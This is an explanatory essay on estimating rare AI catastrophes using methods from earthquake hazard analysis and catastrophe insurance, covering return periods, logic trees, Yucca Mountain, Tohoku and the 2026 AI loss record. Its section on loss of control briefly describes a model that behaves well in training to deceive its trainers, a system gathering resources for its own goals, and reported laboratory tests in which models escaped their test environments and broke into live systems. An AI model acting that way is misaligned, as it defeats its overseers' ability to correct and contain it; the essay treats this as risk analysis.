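# Estimating AI risks with methods from earthquake hazard analysis and catastrophe insurance

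## The problem of estimating disasters that have no record

Risk analysts estimate how often harmful events happen and how much damage they do. For common events, they can count past cases. A motor insurer, for example, can forecast next year's collisions fairly well from last year's. Rare disasters have too few past cases for this method. A seismologist may have to estimate the strongest shaking a dam will face at a site where nobody has ever measured a large earthquake. A nuclear engineer estimates the chance of a meltdown in a reactor design that has never melted down, and a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) sells cover against hurricanes worse than any on record. These professions have spent decades developing methods for estimating such risks, and have had some well-documented failures.

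AI poses the same problem, and its history is much shorter. Governments, insurers and AI developers want to know how likely it is that criminals will use AI to black out a power grid, that a fault in one popular model will stop thousands of firms at once, or that people will be unable to shut down a system that is doing harm. No catastrophe of these kinds is on record, so nobody can estimate how likely they are by dividing the number of past events by the number of years.

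### The vocabulary of risk

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 that a risk has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. In a hypothetical example, a phishing campaign shuts down a regional hospital network (scenario) about once in twenty years (likelihood) and forces the hospitals to cancel two weeks of operations (consequences). Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, and on that basis they criticize AI developers for mostly publishing measurements of what their models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't measure how many attacks would happen per year or how much damage they would do, and it doesn't identify who would attack whom, or by what route.

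The *annual rate* is the expected number of events of a given kind per year, so a river that floods a town four times a century has a rate of 0.04. The *return period* is one divided by the rate, here 25 years. It is an average interval, so a "475-year" earthquake has a rate of about 0.0021 in every year, including the year after the last one. The *exceedance probability* is the chance that shaking, loss or harm passes a stated level within a stated time. Analysts usually convert a rate to a probability by assuming a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of at least one event in t years is then 1 − e^(−λt). By that formula, a building that stands for 50 years has a 10% chance of experiencing shaking stronger than the 475-year level.

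Using a constant rate assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the process producing events does not change over the period studied. This assumption nearly holds for a geological fault that has been building up stress at the same rate for ten thousand years, but not for a criminal market whose tools change every few months.

Two kinds of uncertainty also affect these estimates. *Aleatory uncertainty* is variation that would remain even if the right model were known. Someone who knows that the river's rate is exactly 0.04 still cannot predict the year of the next flood. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which model or parameter value is right, such as whether the river's rate is 0.04 or 0.01. Another century of gauge readings would help to settle that. Touzet and colleagues judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little history, outside researchers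 often cannot examine the models, and developers produce the systems by fitting billions of variables to data, without a blueprint from which to predict behaviour. More knowledge could in principle reduce this uncertainty, but they expect it to persist for as long as developers build AI in the present way.

When there is no record of a complete disaster, analysts often break it into steps. An *event tree* runs forward from a starting event to its possible outcomes, with a probability at each branch. One of Touzet and colleagues' examples starts with the public release, without adequate safeguards, of a model that can write very convincing phishing schemes. The branches are whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences miss the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. With made-up probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, the chance of the worst outcome is their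 product, 0.001 per release. Each figure has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened.

A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its causes. For example, it might start with an election destabilised by AI disinformation and trace it to convincing fakes, reviewers who failed to spot them and algorithms that spread them. The tree joins causes with AND if the failure requires all of them and with OR if any one is enough. It is easy to underestimate the risk at an AND, because the causes may not be independent. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will both fail one time in ten thousand if they are independent, but one time in a hundred if the same flaw defeats both.

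### What a clean record proves

The absence of disasters is some evidence of safety, and the Poisson formula shows how much. If the true rate is λ events a year, the chance of seeing no events in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/T events a year.

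Five years without an event give an upper bound of 0.6 events a year, or one every twenty months. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in the coming year is 45%. Mass-market generative AI has only about four years behind it, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its bound is higher, at 0.75. The true rate may be far lower, but so short a record cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one event in a hundred years would take 300 years without an event, and lowering it to one in ten thousand years would take 30,000.

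Engineers can speed this up by watching many copies of a system at once. A hundred similar reactors running for five years without a meltdown provide 500 reactor-years of evidence and an upper bound of 0.006 meltdowns per reactor per year. This works only if the reactors fail independently. Companies running the same AI model share any defect it has, so ten thousand of them running it for a year do not provide ten thousand independent trials of its worst defect. For that kind of failure, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of separately built models, which is small.

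Even the 3/T bound holds only if the rate is constant. Suppose instead that the rate grows by half every year. Reported AI incidents grew at about that pace between 2022 and 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), which draws on research by the insurance broker WTW. Catastrophes need not grow at the same pace as small incidents, so this figure serves only as a realistic example. The rates for the five years without an event must now add up to no more than 3. If the fifth year's rate is r, the sum is r(1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + 16/81), or about 2.6r, so r can be as high as 1.15. The sixth year's rate can then be as high as 1.7, nearly three times the constant-rate bound, which puts the chance of an event in that year at up to 82%. If nobody knows how fast the rate is growing, or if a new model could make it jump, the five years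 without an event set no upper limit on the sixth year's rate.

One reason a rate can change is that opponents learn. Touzet and colleagues describe an AI system that screens for phishing. Attackers use what they learned from their first hundred failures in attempt 101, so a long run of blocked attacks can come just before a successful one. A naive model that treats each attack as a fresh draw from the same distribution therefore underestimates the risk.

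Bayesian statistics partly solves this problem. The analyst starts with a prior belief about the rate, often an expert's, and updates it on whatever data exist. The resulting estimate can be much lower than 3/T. But when the data are five years without a disaster, nearly all of that reduction comes from the prior, so the analyst needs good reasons for choosing it.

### The AI loss record in 2026

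The existing record of AI incidents and lawsuits is full of small events. In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of insurers' regulatory filings, incident databases and federal lawsuits. Hinton (2026) gives the main counts in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84%) were cases of misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly. The incidents and lawsuits thus mostly concern different things, and neither group much resembles a blackout. Of the six root causes RAND lists, three (model error, security vulnerabilities and malicious fraud) could conceivably grow into a disaster. The other three (copyright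 and information violations, civil rights violations and bad governance by management) describe legal trouble.

The totals also depend heavily on who is counting. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that counted more than 700 generative-AI lawsuits in the United States between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times RAND's number. Patent and copyright claims together made up about 23% of those, while a somewhat broader category made up 60% of RAND's. Incident counts disagree less. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Initiative has 453 for 2025 and the Stanford AI Index has 362. Both counts rose by about half from the year before, and this agreement makes the trend more credible. Neither count gives insurers the rate they need, because neither comes with a measure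 of *exposure*, meaning the people, assets or operations that an event could harm. Incidents could rise by half because AI became more dangerous, because 50% more people were using it, or because journalists were paying more attention.

Insurers' own claims ought to be better evidence, since somebody has checked them and paid out money. Allianz Commercial, the corporate insurance arm of the German insurer, reported on its claims in November 2026. Businesses now rank AI second among their worries in the company's annual survey, up from tenth a year earlier, yet AI would not make the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data. Allianz attributes much of the gap to how claims are filed. Hinton (2026) explains in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that many AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' insurance, and most insurers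 have no system for tagging them. AI's role can also be missed because staff may be using tools that their employer doesn't know about, or because AI is often only one of several causes. One large retailer used AI to run its forecasting, inventory and warehouses on a platform that went down in a cyber-related outage. AI had not caused the outage, but the distribution centres had to go back to paper, and Allianz judged that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. Allianz now has a category for such losses, but an insurer without one would record a cyber claim.

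Allianz's phrase "tip of the iceberg" is a guess about unseen losses, and an insurer that sells AI cover has some interest in people believing that AI losses are larger than they appear. The labelling problem is easier to believe, because RAND found that most insurers' policies neither include nor exclude AI, which would cause such a problem.

The sizes of the losses are no more help than the counts. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes several known cases. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false statements, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The average of those three is about $508 million, but without the largest it is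 about $12.5 million. These cases are hand-picked and not a sample, but real loss data with so wide a spread behave the same way. The mean depends on whether the period includes the biggest case, and a period without a catastrophe gives no hint of what one would cost. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, lists large average losses among the three main obstacles to insuring generative AI, along with excessive maximum losses and the insurer's inability to see what the customer is doing. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also reports that insurers lack incident data reliable enough to predict from.

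The 2026 record might be enough to put a rough price on the risk of chatbot errors or deepfake fraud. But it contains no catastrophes, so it can't be used to calculate how often they occur, and there is no good reason to think that the small losses it does contain are scaled-down versions of a catastrophic one.

### Three kinds of failure

The disasters people fear from AI come about in different ways, and a method that suits one may be useless for another.

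*Misuse* is harm people do deliberately with AI's help, such as fraud, cyber attacks or making weapons. It has the best data of the three because these crimes existed before AI. The FBI put Americans' losses to AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025, a figure Hinton takes from the Allianz report. An analyst has to estimate *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI. This is difficult because the attacker is an *adaptive adversary*, who chooses targets and methods in response to defences.

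*Simultaneous failure of a shared system* can happen without anyone intending harm. Thousands of unrelated firms build on the same few models, so a defect in one model, or an outage at its supplier, affects every firm that uses it at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford one provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers call this build-up of losses from a single cause *accumulation*. The nearest precedent is from ordinary software, when a fault at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 caused outages at a great many of its customers at once.

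*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is causing harm. Touzet and colleagues draw a diagram with loss of control at the centre, possible causes on one side and consequences on the other. One cause is a model that behaves well in training in order to deceive its trainers, and one consequence is a system that gathers resources for its own goals. The diagram also places barriers on both sides, from adversarial testing beforehand to an internationally coordinated shutdown afterwards. There is no record of such a disaster, only of near misses whose meaning is uncertain. The Allianz report mentions laboratory tests in which models escaped their test environment and broke into live systems. An insurer can learn from a bad hurricane season and reprice, but the worst loss of control might leave nobody able to use the data.

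The three can combine. A criminal may release an agent that nobody can then stop, or an attacker may use a hidden flaw in a shared model to take over every copy. They still need separate estimates, because each estimate depends on different things staying constant.

### Four questions for any estimate

Every method for estimating unrecorded disasters needs a substitute for the missing record, such as physical theory, a simulation, a related type of event, laboratory tests or expert opinion. These substitutes are not equally good, so the first thing to check about an estimate is which one it used. Touzet and colleagues warn that people are biased towards numbers and give a precise-looking figure more weight than its source deserves.

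Analysts estimating the risk of a disaster that has no record must assume that something is constant, or they could not use the past to learn about the future. For an earthquake, it may be the speed at which two plates move. For an AI system, it could be the skill of attackers, the share of firms that use one supplier, or the way a model behaves when it is no longer under test, but few of these have stayed constant for even two years.

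A model can have every probability right and still badly misestimate the total loss if it treats a thousand losses with one cause as independent. It can make the same error by treating safeguards that share a weakness as independent.

No one can check an estimated rate of one in ten thousand a year by waiting for the event. Sometimes the estimate can be tested indirectly, because the same method may also give predictions for smaller and more frequent events, or for many places at once, and those predictions can turn out wrong within a few years. If the method gives no such predictions, readers can judge the estimate only by the analyst's reasoning.

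## How seismologists calculate earthquake hazard at a site

In the 1960s, an engineer who asked a seismologist how hard the ground might shake under a new dam usually got one or two numbers, such as the "maximum credible" intensity. In *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, Cornell (1968) complained that seismologists seldom defined these numbers, and suspected that they chose them more cautiously for more important projects. He thought engineers should decide how cautious to be, because they knew what extra strength would cost. One or two numbers also couldn't show how quickly the risk fell as the design got stronger. Cornell proposed giving engineers a curve that showed the return period of every level of shaking.

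*Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) explains a deeper problem with the idea of a worst case. In a region where earthquakes can start anywhere, the worst case is the largest conceivable earthquake directly under the site, however unlikely that is. Even for that earthquake, someone can always propose slightly stronger shaking. Engineers still use the abbreviation MCE, but it now means "maximum considered earthquake".

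Cornell's approach is now called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. The US Geological Survey (USGS) used essentially the same technique for a 1976 map of probable ground acceleration.

### From faults to a rate of shaking

The analyst first lists every source of earthquakes that could shake the site. A source may be a known fault or an area whose earthquakes nobody has matched to faults. Cornell worked through an example with an imaginary site on a plain. Deep sediments hid the plain's geology, so he assumed that future earthquakes were equally likely anywhere on it. Two faults lay exposed to the northwest, and only the farther one had a record of past earthquakes. The nearer fault had similar geology, so he gave it the same earthquake rate per kilometre. By the figures in his table, the nearer fault accounts for about 40% of the site's acceleration hazard.

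Each source needs a rate and a distribution of magnitudes. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter studied earthquake counts in 1944 and found that they generally follow a simple rule:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b is how fast N falls as M rises. Typically b is about 1, so earthquakes become ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. A region with a = 5 and b = 1 has ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, one a year of magnitude 5 or more, and one a century of magnitude 7 or more. Analysts can therefore use twenty years of measurements to estimate the rate of earthquakes larger than any that instruments there have recorded. Magnitude depends on the area of the fault that breaks, which limits how large an earthquake can be. The rule has no such limit, so analysts often cut off the distribution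 at a maximum magnitude.

Seismologists usually calculate the distances from the geometry of a source, assuming that earthquakes are equally likely at every point of it. For example, if a site is 10 km from the middle of a straight 100 km fault, future earthquakes on the fault will start between 10 and 51 km away.

The analyst then needs the chance of strong shaking at each magnitude and distance. Seismologists estimate it by fitting a formula to recordings of past earthquakes. Baker teaches with a simple, obsolete formula from 1979 for peak ground acceleration (PGA), measured in g, the acceleration of gravity:

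ln PGA = −0.152 + 0.859M − 1.803 ln(R + 25)

R is the distance in kilometres. The formula gives the median shaking, and the logarithm of the shaking has a standard deviation of 0.57. At 10 km from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, half of all readings should exceed 0.38 g and about 4% should exceed 1 g. Real readings vary this widely. In Taiwan's 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake, instruments 1 to 3 km from the rupture recorded values from 0.15 g to more than 1 g for the same measure of shaking.

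Cornell's 1968 version used a single level of shaking for each magnitude and distance, with no scatter. Many studies in the 1970s and 1980s also left scatter out or understated it. Bommer and Abrahamson consider this the main reason later studies, which included scatter properly, estimated stronger shaking at the same sites.

Finally, the analyst adds everything up. The annual rate at which shaking Y exceeds a level y is

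λ(Y > y) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(Y > y | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dr dm

In this equation, called the hazard integral, νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes above some minimum size from source i, and fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r) are the probability densities of their magnitudes and distances. P(Y > y | m, r) is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than y. The double integral averages that chance over all the earthquakes the source can produce. Repeating the calculation for many values of y gives the hazard curve.

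The Poisson formula, P = 1 − e^(−λt), converts λ, the yearly rate of shaking above a given level, into P, the chance of at least one such event in t years. If engineers accept a 10% chance in 50 years, then e^(−50λ) = 0.9, so λ = −ln(0.9)/50, or about 0.0021 a year, and the return period, 1/λ, is about 475 years. This figure follows from the choice of 10% and 50 years and has no geological meaning.

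Suppose two earthquake sources affect a site. Source A produces 0.02 earthquakes a year, each with a 0.05 chance of causing shaking above 0.3 g at the site. Source B produces only 0.002 a year, but they are larger, and each has a 0.4 chance. Shaking above 0.3 g therefore occurs 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 times a year from A and 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008 times a year from B. The total is 0.0018 times a year, a return period of about 556 years, or an 8.6% chance in 50 years. B has a tenth as many earthquakes as A but contributes 44% of the hazard. Large, rare earthquakes contribute an even greater share at stronger levels of shaking. In a two-fault example of Baker's, the fault with the larger and rarer earthquakes contributes 23% of the hazard above 0.38 g and 42% above 1 g.

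### Weighing rival models

Suppose geologists disagree about B's rate, and some read the evidence as 0.006 a year instead of 0.002. A *logic tree* keeps both possibilities as alternative models, each with a weight. Say the rate of 0.002 gets a weight of 0.7 and the rate of 0.006 gets 0.3. (A later section covers how experts set such weights.) The total hazard is 0.0018 a year if B's rate is 0.002, and 0.001 + 0.006 × 0.4 = 0.0034 if it is 0.006. The weighted mean is 0.7 × 0.0018 + 0.3 × 0.0034 = 0.00228 a year, or about an 11% chance in 50 years. The median is still 0.0018, because that value has more than half the weight.

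The gap between the mean and the median widens if the minority's estimate is higher. If the dissenting geologists had put B's rate at 0.06, the mean would be 0.00876 a year, a return period of 114 years. The median return period would still be 556 years.

*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that the mean is always the better choice when a decision needs a single number, partly because it fits with cost-benefit analysis. Someone trying to minimise expected losses should consider both how severe the hazard is under the minority view and how many people hold that view, and only the mean reflects both. But the mean can depend heavily on one extreme branch whose weight is little more than a guess, while the median is less sensitive to such a branch. Some published maps use the median, including the 475-year hazard map in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment (Horizontal PGA) for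 Fennoscandia* (Wahlström and Grünthal, 2001). In the example here, a designer who used the median would prepare for weaker 475-year shaking than one who used the mean.

Both summaries depend on the logic tree. The weights on its branches are true probabilities only if the branches don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that trees meet these requirements in practice. For instance, two formulas fitted to mostly the same recordings are hardly separate possibilities, and the right model may be one that nobody has thought of. According to the documentation of OpenQuake, a hazard modelling program, logic trees in this field date from a 1984 proposal, and there has been intense debate since 2005 about what the weights and results mean.

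### Filling the gaps in the record

Seismologists can partly make up for missing records of large earthquakes by counting small ones and applying the Gutenberg–Richter rule. Geologists can also estimate how often a fault has large earthquakes, even if nobody has recorded one there, by measuring how fast its two sides move past each other over many thousands of years. This movement builds up strain, which earthquakes release. *Supplemental Earthquake Ground Motion Input for a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2008) reports that the faults that matter most at Yucca Mountain in Nevada move 0.01 to 0.05 mm a year on average. If each large earthquake moved a fault by a metre, each of these faults would have one about every 20,000 to 100,000 years.

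Traces of ancient earthquakes provide another estimate. *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) describes a geological record of the local faults that probably includes every movement of more than 10 to 15 cm in the past 100,000 years. The largest earthquake in the record, of about magnitude 6.7, moved the ground by a total of 2.7 metres across three faults some 77,000 years ago.

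These kinds of evidence don't always agree. In the characteristic earthquake model, a common alternative to Gutenberg–Richter, some faults repeatedly produce large earthquakes of about the same size, more often than would be predicted from the number of small ones. Cornell warned that there were too few data on the largest magnitudes to support "this or any other assumption" with confidence.

Cornell also had to assume that the rate of earthquakes stays constant and that one earthquake doesn't affect the chance of the next. He knew this was not quite true, since earthquakes have aftershocks and a fault that has just broken should need time to build up strain again. But he judged that the data for large earthquakes, with aftershocks left out, did not clearly contradict the assumptions. If the analyst knows how the rate changes, they can replace λt in the Poisson formula with the integral of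 the rate over the period.

### Yucca Mountain

The United States designated Yucca Mountain as the site of an underground repository for its most radioactive waste. *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement* (2001) describes the site's hazard study, completed in 1998. Six teams of three experts assessed the faults, and seven other experts assessed the shaking. They calculated shaking for annual probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. But federal rules required the repository project to consider any event with more than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, which is about 10⁻⁸ a year.

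When analysts extended the curves that far, the mean peak acceleration was 3 g at an annual probability of 10⁻⁶, 6 g at 10⁻⁷ and 11 g at 10⁻⁸. The ground velocity at 10⁻⁸ was 13 metres a second, but the highest anyone had observed in an earthquake was 2 to 3. Hanks and colleagues report that most qualified seismologists regard the upper end of these figures as physically impossible.

A rate of 10⁻⁸ a year means once in 100 million years, and the mountain is only about 10 million years old. The rate can still make sense because it also depends on how few large earthquakes produce such strong shaking. The faults that contribute most to the hazard have a large earthquake every 50,000 to 100,000 years, so one in 10 or 20 of those earthquakes would exceed the shaking calculated for 10⁻⁶ a year, and one in 1,000 or 2,000 would exceed the shaking calculated for 10⁻⁸. The extreme figures therefore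 came from the far end of the scatter in shaking, where there were hardly any data. The experts had described that scatter with a lognormal curve, which never falls to zero, so the calculated shaking kept rising as the probability fell.

Disagreement among the experts pushed the mean up further. Anderson, one of the seven, contributed about half of the acceleration hazard at 10⁻⁶ a year. *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2006) recounts that he had widened his uncertainty range near the end of the study because he thought all the models might be wrong and was concerned that they predicted stronger shaking than some precariously balanced rocks seemed to allow. Although the rocks were a reason to expect weaker shaking, he widened the range equally in both directions, which raised the mean. At about 10⁻⁶ a year the mean curve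 rose above the 85th percentile of the logic tree, so a user of the median would have seen a much lower hazard.

The Department of Energy then paid for a five-year, $5 million research programme on extreme shaking. The researchers distinguished physically impossible shaking from shaking that has not happened yet. To find a physical limit, a team led by D. J. Andrews simulated an earthquake that released nearly all the available stress on a fault beside the site. In the simulation, the fault slipped 15 metres, more than twice as far as in any known earthquake of its type. Even so, the horizontal velocity at the level of the waste was at most 3.6 metres a second, partly because rock under extreme stress gives way and absorbs energy (*Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, 2007).

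This limit is uncertain. More extreme assumptions about stress and friction could have raised the simulated velocities by a third, and at a workshop in 2007 the seismologist Walter Silva objected that nobody had tested the simulation against a real earthquake. But neither point would make a velocity of 13 metres a second plausible again.

The landscape at Yucca Mountain provided evidence about how strongly the ground had shaken in the past. Underground nuclear tests nearby had shaken the ground at 5 to 10 metres a second and shattered the cliffs above them, leaving piles of broken rock. The west face of Yucca Mountain has no piles like these, although boulders there can survive for hundreds of thousands of years. Inside the mountain, small cavities in the volcanic rock have survived undamaged for 12 million years. Hanks and colleagues think it unlikely that the shaking there ever exceeded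 1 or 2 metres a second in that time.

Researchers used the balanced rocks to test the 1998 curve numerically. They worked out how much shaking would topple each rock and how long it had stood there, then lowered the curve until that rock had a 5% chance of surviving. The 3/T bound for a clean record comes from the same reasoning. For one stack called Tripod, which had been precarious for 60,000 to 75,000 years, they had to lower the curve by a factor of 22 to 27. If the rocks had been this fragile for only 15,000 years, which the researchers treat as the minimum, the evidence against the curve would be much weaker.

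Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 mean was too high even at rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ a year, mainly because newer formulas predict weaker shaking. They proposed cutting off the curve at the physical limits. They rejected the easy remedy of cutting off the scatter at two or three standard deviations because they knew of no justification for it.

The repository project had already adjusted its own curves in *Supplemental Earthquake Ground Motion Input for a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain*. It based the adjustment on the undamaged rock and an assumed distribution for the largest stress an earthquake might release. The distribution had the greater effect and depended partly on expert judgement. Gail Atkinson, one of the seismologists the project consulted, believed a physical limit existed but saw no defensible basis for putting a number on it.

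### Finding the same terms for AI

Engineers have used this kind of reasoning outside seismology. In *Quantitative Seismic Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2018) names the space shuttle's tiles as a similar problem she had worked on. The tiles had fixed places on a known vehicle, so an analyst could list them much as a seismologist lists faults, but it is less clear what an analyst of AI risk should list.

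For the simultaneous failure of a shared system, the sources could be the companies that run widely used models and the data centres they depend on, which make a short and fairly stable list. For misuse, a source might be a criminal group with access to a capable model, but groups split up, change their methods and copy each other, so a list of them would soon be out of date. For loss of control, the sources might be all the AI systems that act with little supervision, which outsiders would find hard to count.

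When a fault had no recorded earthquakes, Cornell used the earthquake rate of a similar fault. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a new model fails as often as the previous one. This seems reasonable for outages if a company runs both models on the same equipment. It is much harder to justify for dangerous behaviour, because developers build new models to do things that the old ones couldn't.

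A magnitude scale has to measure the event separately from the damage, so that an earthquake in an empty desert can still be a magnitude 7. The best-known figures for AI incidents, such as Arup's loss to a deepfake, measure damage, which depends on who was deceived and how much money they could transfer. For an AI provider's outage, analysts could multiply the hours of service lost by the share of the provider's traffic affected. Loss of control has no obvious equivalent measure. A model's score on a capability test describes the source of possible incidents, so it is more like the length of a fault than the magnitude of an earthquake.

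The slip rate is the hardest term to replace when applying this calculation to AI. Strain builds up on a fault and must eventually be released, so seismologists can use the slip rate to estimate how often earthquakes will occur even on a fault with no recorded earthquakes. The number of AI agents in use, or of attempted attacks, would help measure exposure, but even a billion harmless requests to a model do not build up to a disaster that must eventually happen. AI use can also grow severalfold within a few years, whereas geologists can average a fault's movement over many thousands of years.

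Attenuation, the weakening of shaking with distance, has a partial counterpart in AI risk. Distance could be the number of steps between a failed model and a firm. A firm that uses the model directly would be close, one whose supplier uses it would be further away, and one with a backup model would be further still. Analysts could fit a formula to logs of past outages, as seismologists have fitted theirs to thousands of recordings from dozens of earthquakes. Unlike seismic waves, however, a copied defect does not weaken as it spreads. In cases of misuse, the attacker chooses the target, so a formula fitted to past attacks may fail as soon as the attacker changes strategy.

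Even with all these terms, the hazard integral would describe only one firm at a time. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of being stopped by an AI failure. On average, ten firms stop each year, whether they stop separately or all stop together once a century. An insurer that could easily pay for ten stoppages a year might go bankrupt if a thousand happened at once. To tell these cases apart, the insurer needs a model that estimates how each event affects all of its customers together.

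The case for extrapolating from small AI incidents to large ones is weak. The Gutenberg–Richter law is based on earthquake counts from many regions and over several units of magnitude, and slip on faults causes both small and large earthquakes. AI incidents are much more mixed. Most of those that RAND counted were misinformation or deepfakes, which are a different kind of event from a power cut. Even if a graph of all AI losses by size formed a straight line, that would be no reason to extend it to disasters with different causes.

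Outages of similar services are a better candidate. Suppose a group of providers has 100 outages a year lasting over an hour and ten lasting over ten hours. If the same pattern continued, outages of over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, would happen once a decade. This estimate depends heavily on the slope, which is 1 here on a logarithmic scale. With a slope of 0.7 beyond ten hours, the six-week outage would happen every two and a half years, and with 1.3 it would happen every forty. The pattern also might not hold for outages that long. Engineers can often reverse a bad update within hours, so a six-week outage would probably have a different kind of cause, such as a war or a bankruptcy. The pattern may be good enough to estimate the frequency of thirty-hour outages from that of ten-hour ones. For loss of control, the closest equivalent to a small event is a failure in a test, and a later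 section discusses the problems with extrapolating from those.

Some AI losses have upper limits, just as the strength of rock limits ground shaking at Yucca Mountain. A faulty model cannot stop more firms than depend on it, and an insurer whose policies all have payout limits cannot owe more in claims than the sum of those limits. It is harder to name such a limit for losses from misuse or loss of control.

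Logic trees can be used for AI risk without changes, but the choice between mean and median could matter far more than it does for earthquakes. Suppose that six of seven equally weighted experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.001% a year and the seventh puts it at 10%. The median is 0.001%, while the mean is about 1.4%, almost entirely because of the seventh expert. When one expert had a similar influence at Yucca Mountain, researchers could check the result against rocks that had stood there for tens of thousands of years.

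## The 2011 Tohoku earthquake and the testing of hazard estimates

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Tohoku, in northeastern Japan. The tsunami poured over sea walls 10 metres high. More than 19,000 people died or went missing, and the damage, which included crippled nuclear power plants, came to at least $200 billion. The year before, the government had published detailed national estimates of earthquake hazard that put Tohoku among the safer regions. Seismologists have since argued about whether the problem was those estimates or the method behind them, and about how anyone could tell.

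### The assumption that failed

The Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee divided the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, into segments. It expected the largest earthquakes there to have magnitudes between 7 and 8, and gave a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, on the Tohoku coast, a 99% chance within 30 years. *Why Earthquake Hazard Maps Often Fail and What to Do About It* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) explains that the committee assumed the segments would not break together, but five of them did in 2011. An earthquake's magnitude depends mainly on the area that breaks, so the 2011 earthquake was much larger than expected and released about 150 times the energy of the one forecast off Miyagi.

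The assumption had scientific support. In 1980 Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes at trenches around the world. Magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to happen only where a plate younger than 80 million years was sinking faster than 50 mm a year. This was physically plausible, because a young, buoyant plate moving fast should grip the plate above it more tightly. The known history off Tohoku also appeared to contain no giant earthquakes, and seismologists supposed that much of the plate movement there happened without earthquakes.

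By 2010 there was evidence against all of this. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had reached magnitude 9.3 at a trench where the 1980 rule predicted a maximum of about 8, and with newer data the worldwide pattern disappeared. The pattern had come from a short record, because fewer than one magnitude 9 earthquake happens per decade worldwide and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950. Geologists had found deposits from a huge tsunami that struck Tohoku in the year 869. Satellite measurements showed strain building up faster than it would if the plates were slipping without earthquakes. The committee had not yet worked these findings into its map.

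Some researchers had already published higher limits. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012) lists earlier estimates of the largest possible earthquake at such trenches, ranging from magnitude 8.5 to 9.6. *Tohoku Earthquake: A Surprise?* (2011), published after the disaster, puts the return period of a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku at roughly 350 years. At that rate, the chance of one in any 30 years is about 8%.

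### Bad luck or a bad model

Stein and colleagues report that the 2010 map gave less than a 0.1% chance, over 30 years, of shaking at "6-lower", a damaging level on the Japanese intensity scale. That implies a return period of more than 30,000 years, but the 2011 earthquake caused such shaking within two years of the map. This could still have been bad luck. If a country had 1,000 independent districts, each with a 0.1% chance over 30 years, about one district would have such shaking every 30 years on average, and people would then focus on that district.

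Luck cannot explain why five segments broke together in 2011, because a model in which segments never break together gives that event a probability of zero. A single occurrence therefore refutes the model. But the model is an input to Cornell's hazard calculation, and the calculation itself would have handled a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku if someone had entered one.

The critics think the problem is more than one wrong input. Castaños and Lomnitz had asked in the title of a 2002 paper whether probabilistic seismic hazard analysis was science. After Tohoku, Robert Geller pointed out that every earthquake since 1979 to kill ten or more people in Japan had struck a place with a relatively low probability on Japan's hazard map, and concluded that the map and its methods should be abandoned. Stein and colleagues added cases from other countries. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China killed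 more than 80,000 people on a fault that mapmakers had rated low-hazard because it had shown little recent activity. In 2011 the ground in Christchurch, New Zealand, shook much harder than the map there had predicted for the next 10,000 years. Stein and colleagues admit that a list of disasters is biased against the maps, because it leaves out the places where little happened.

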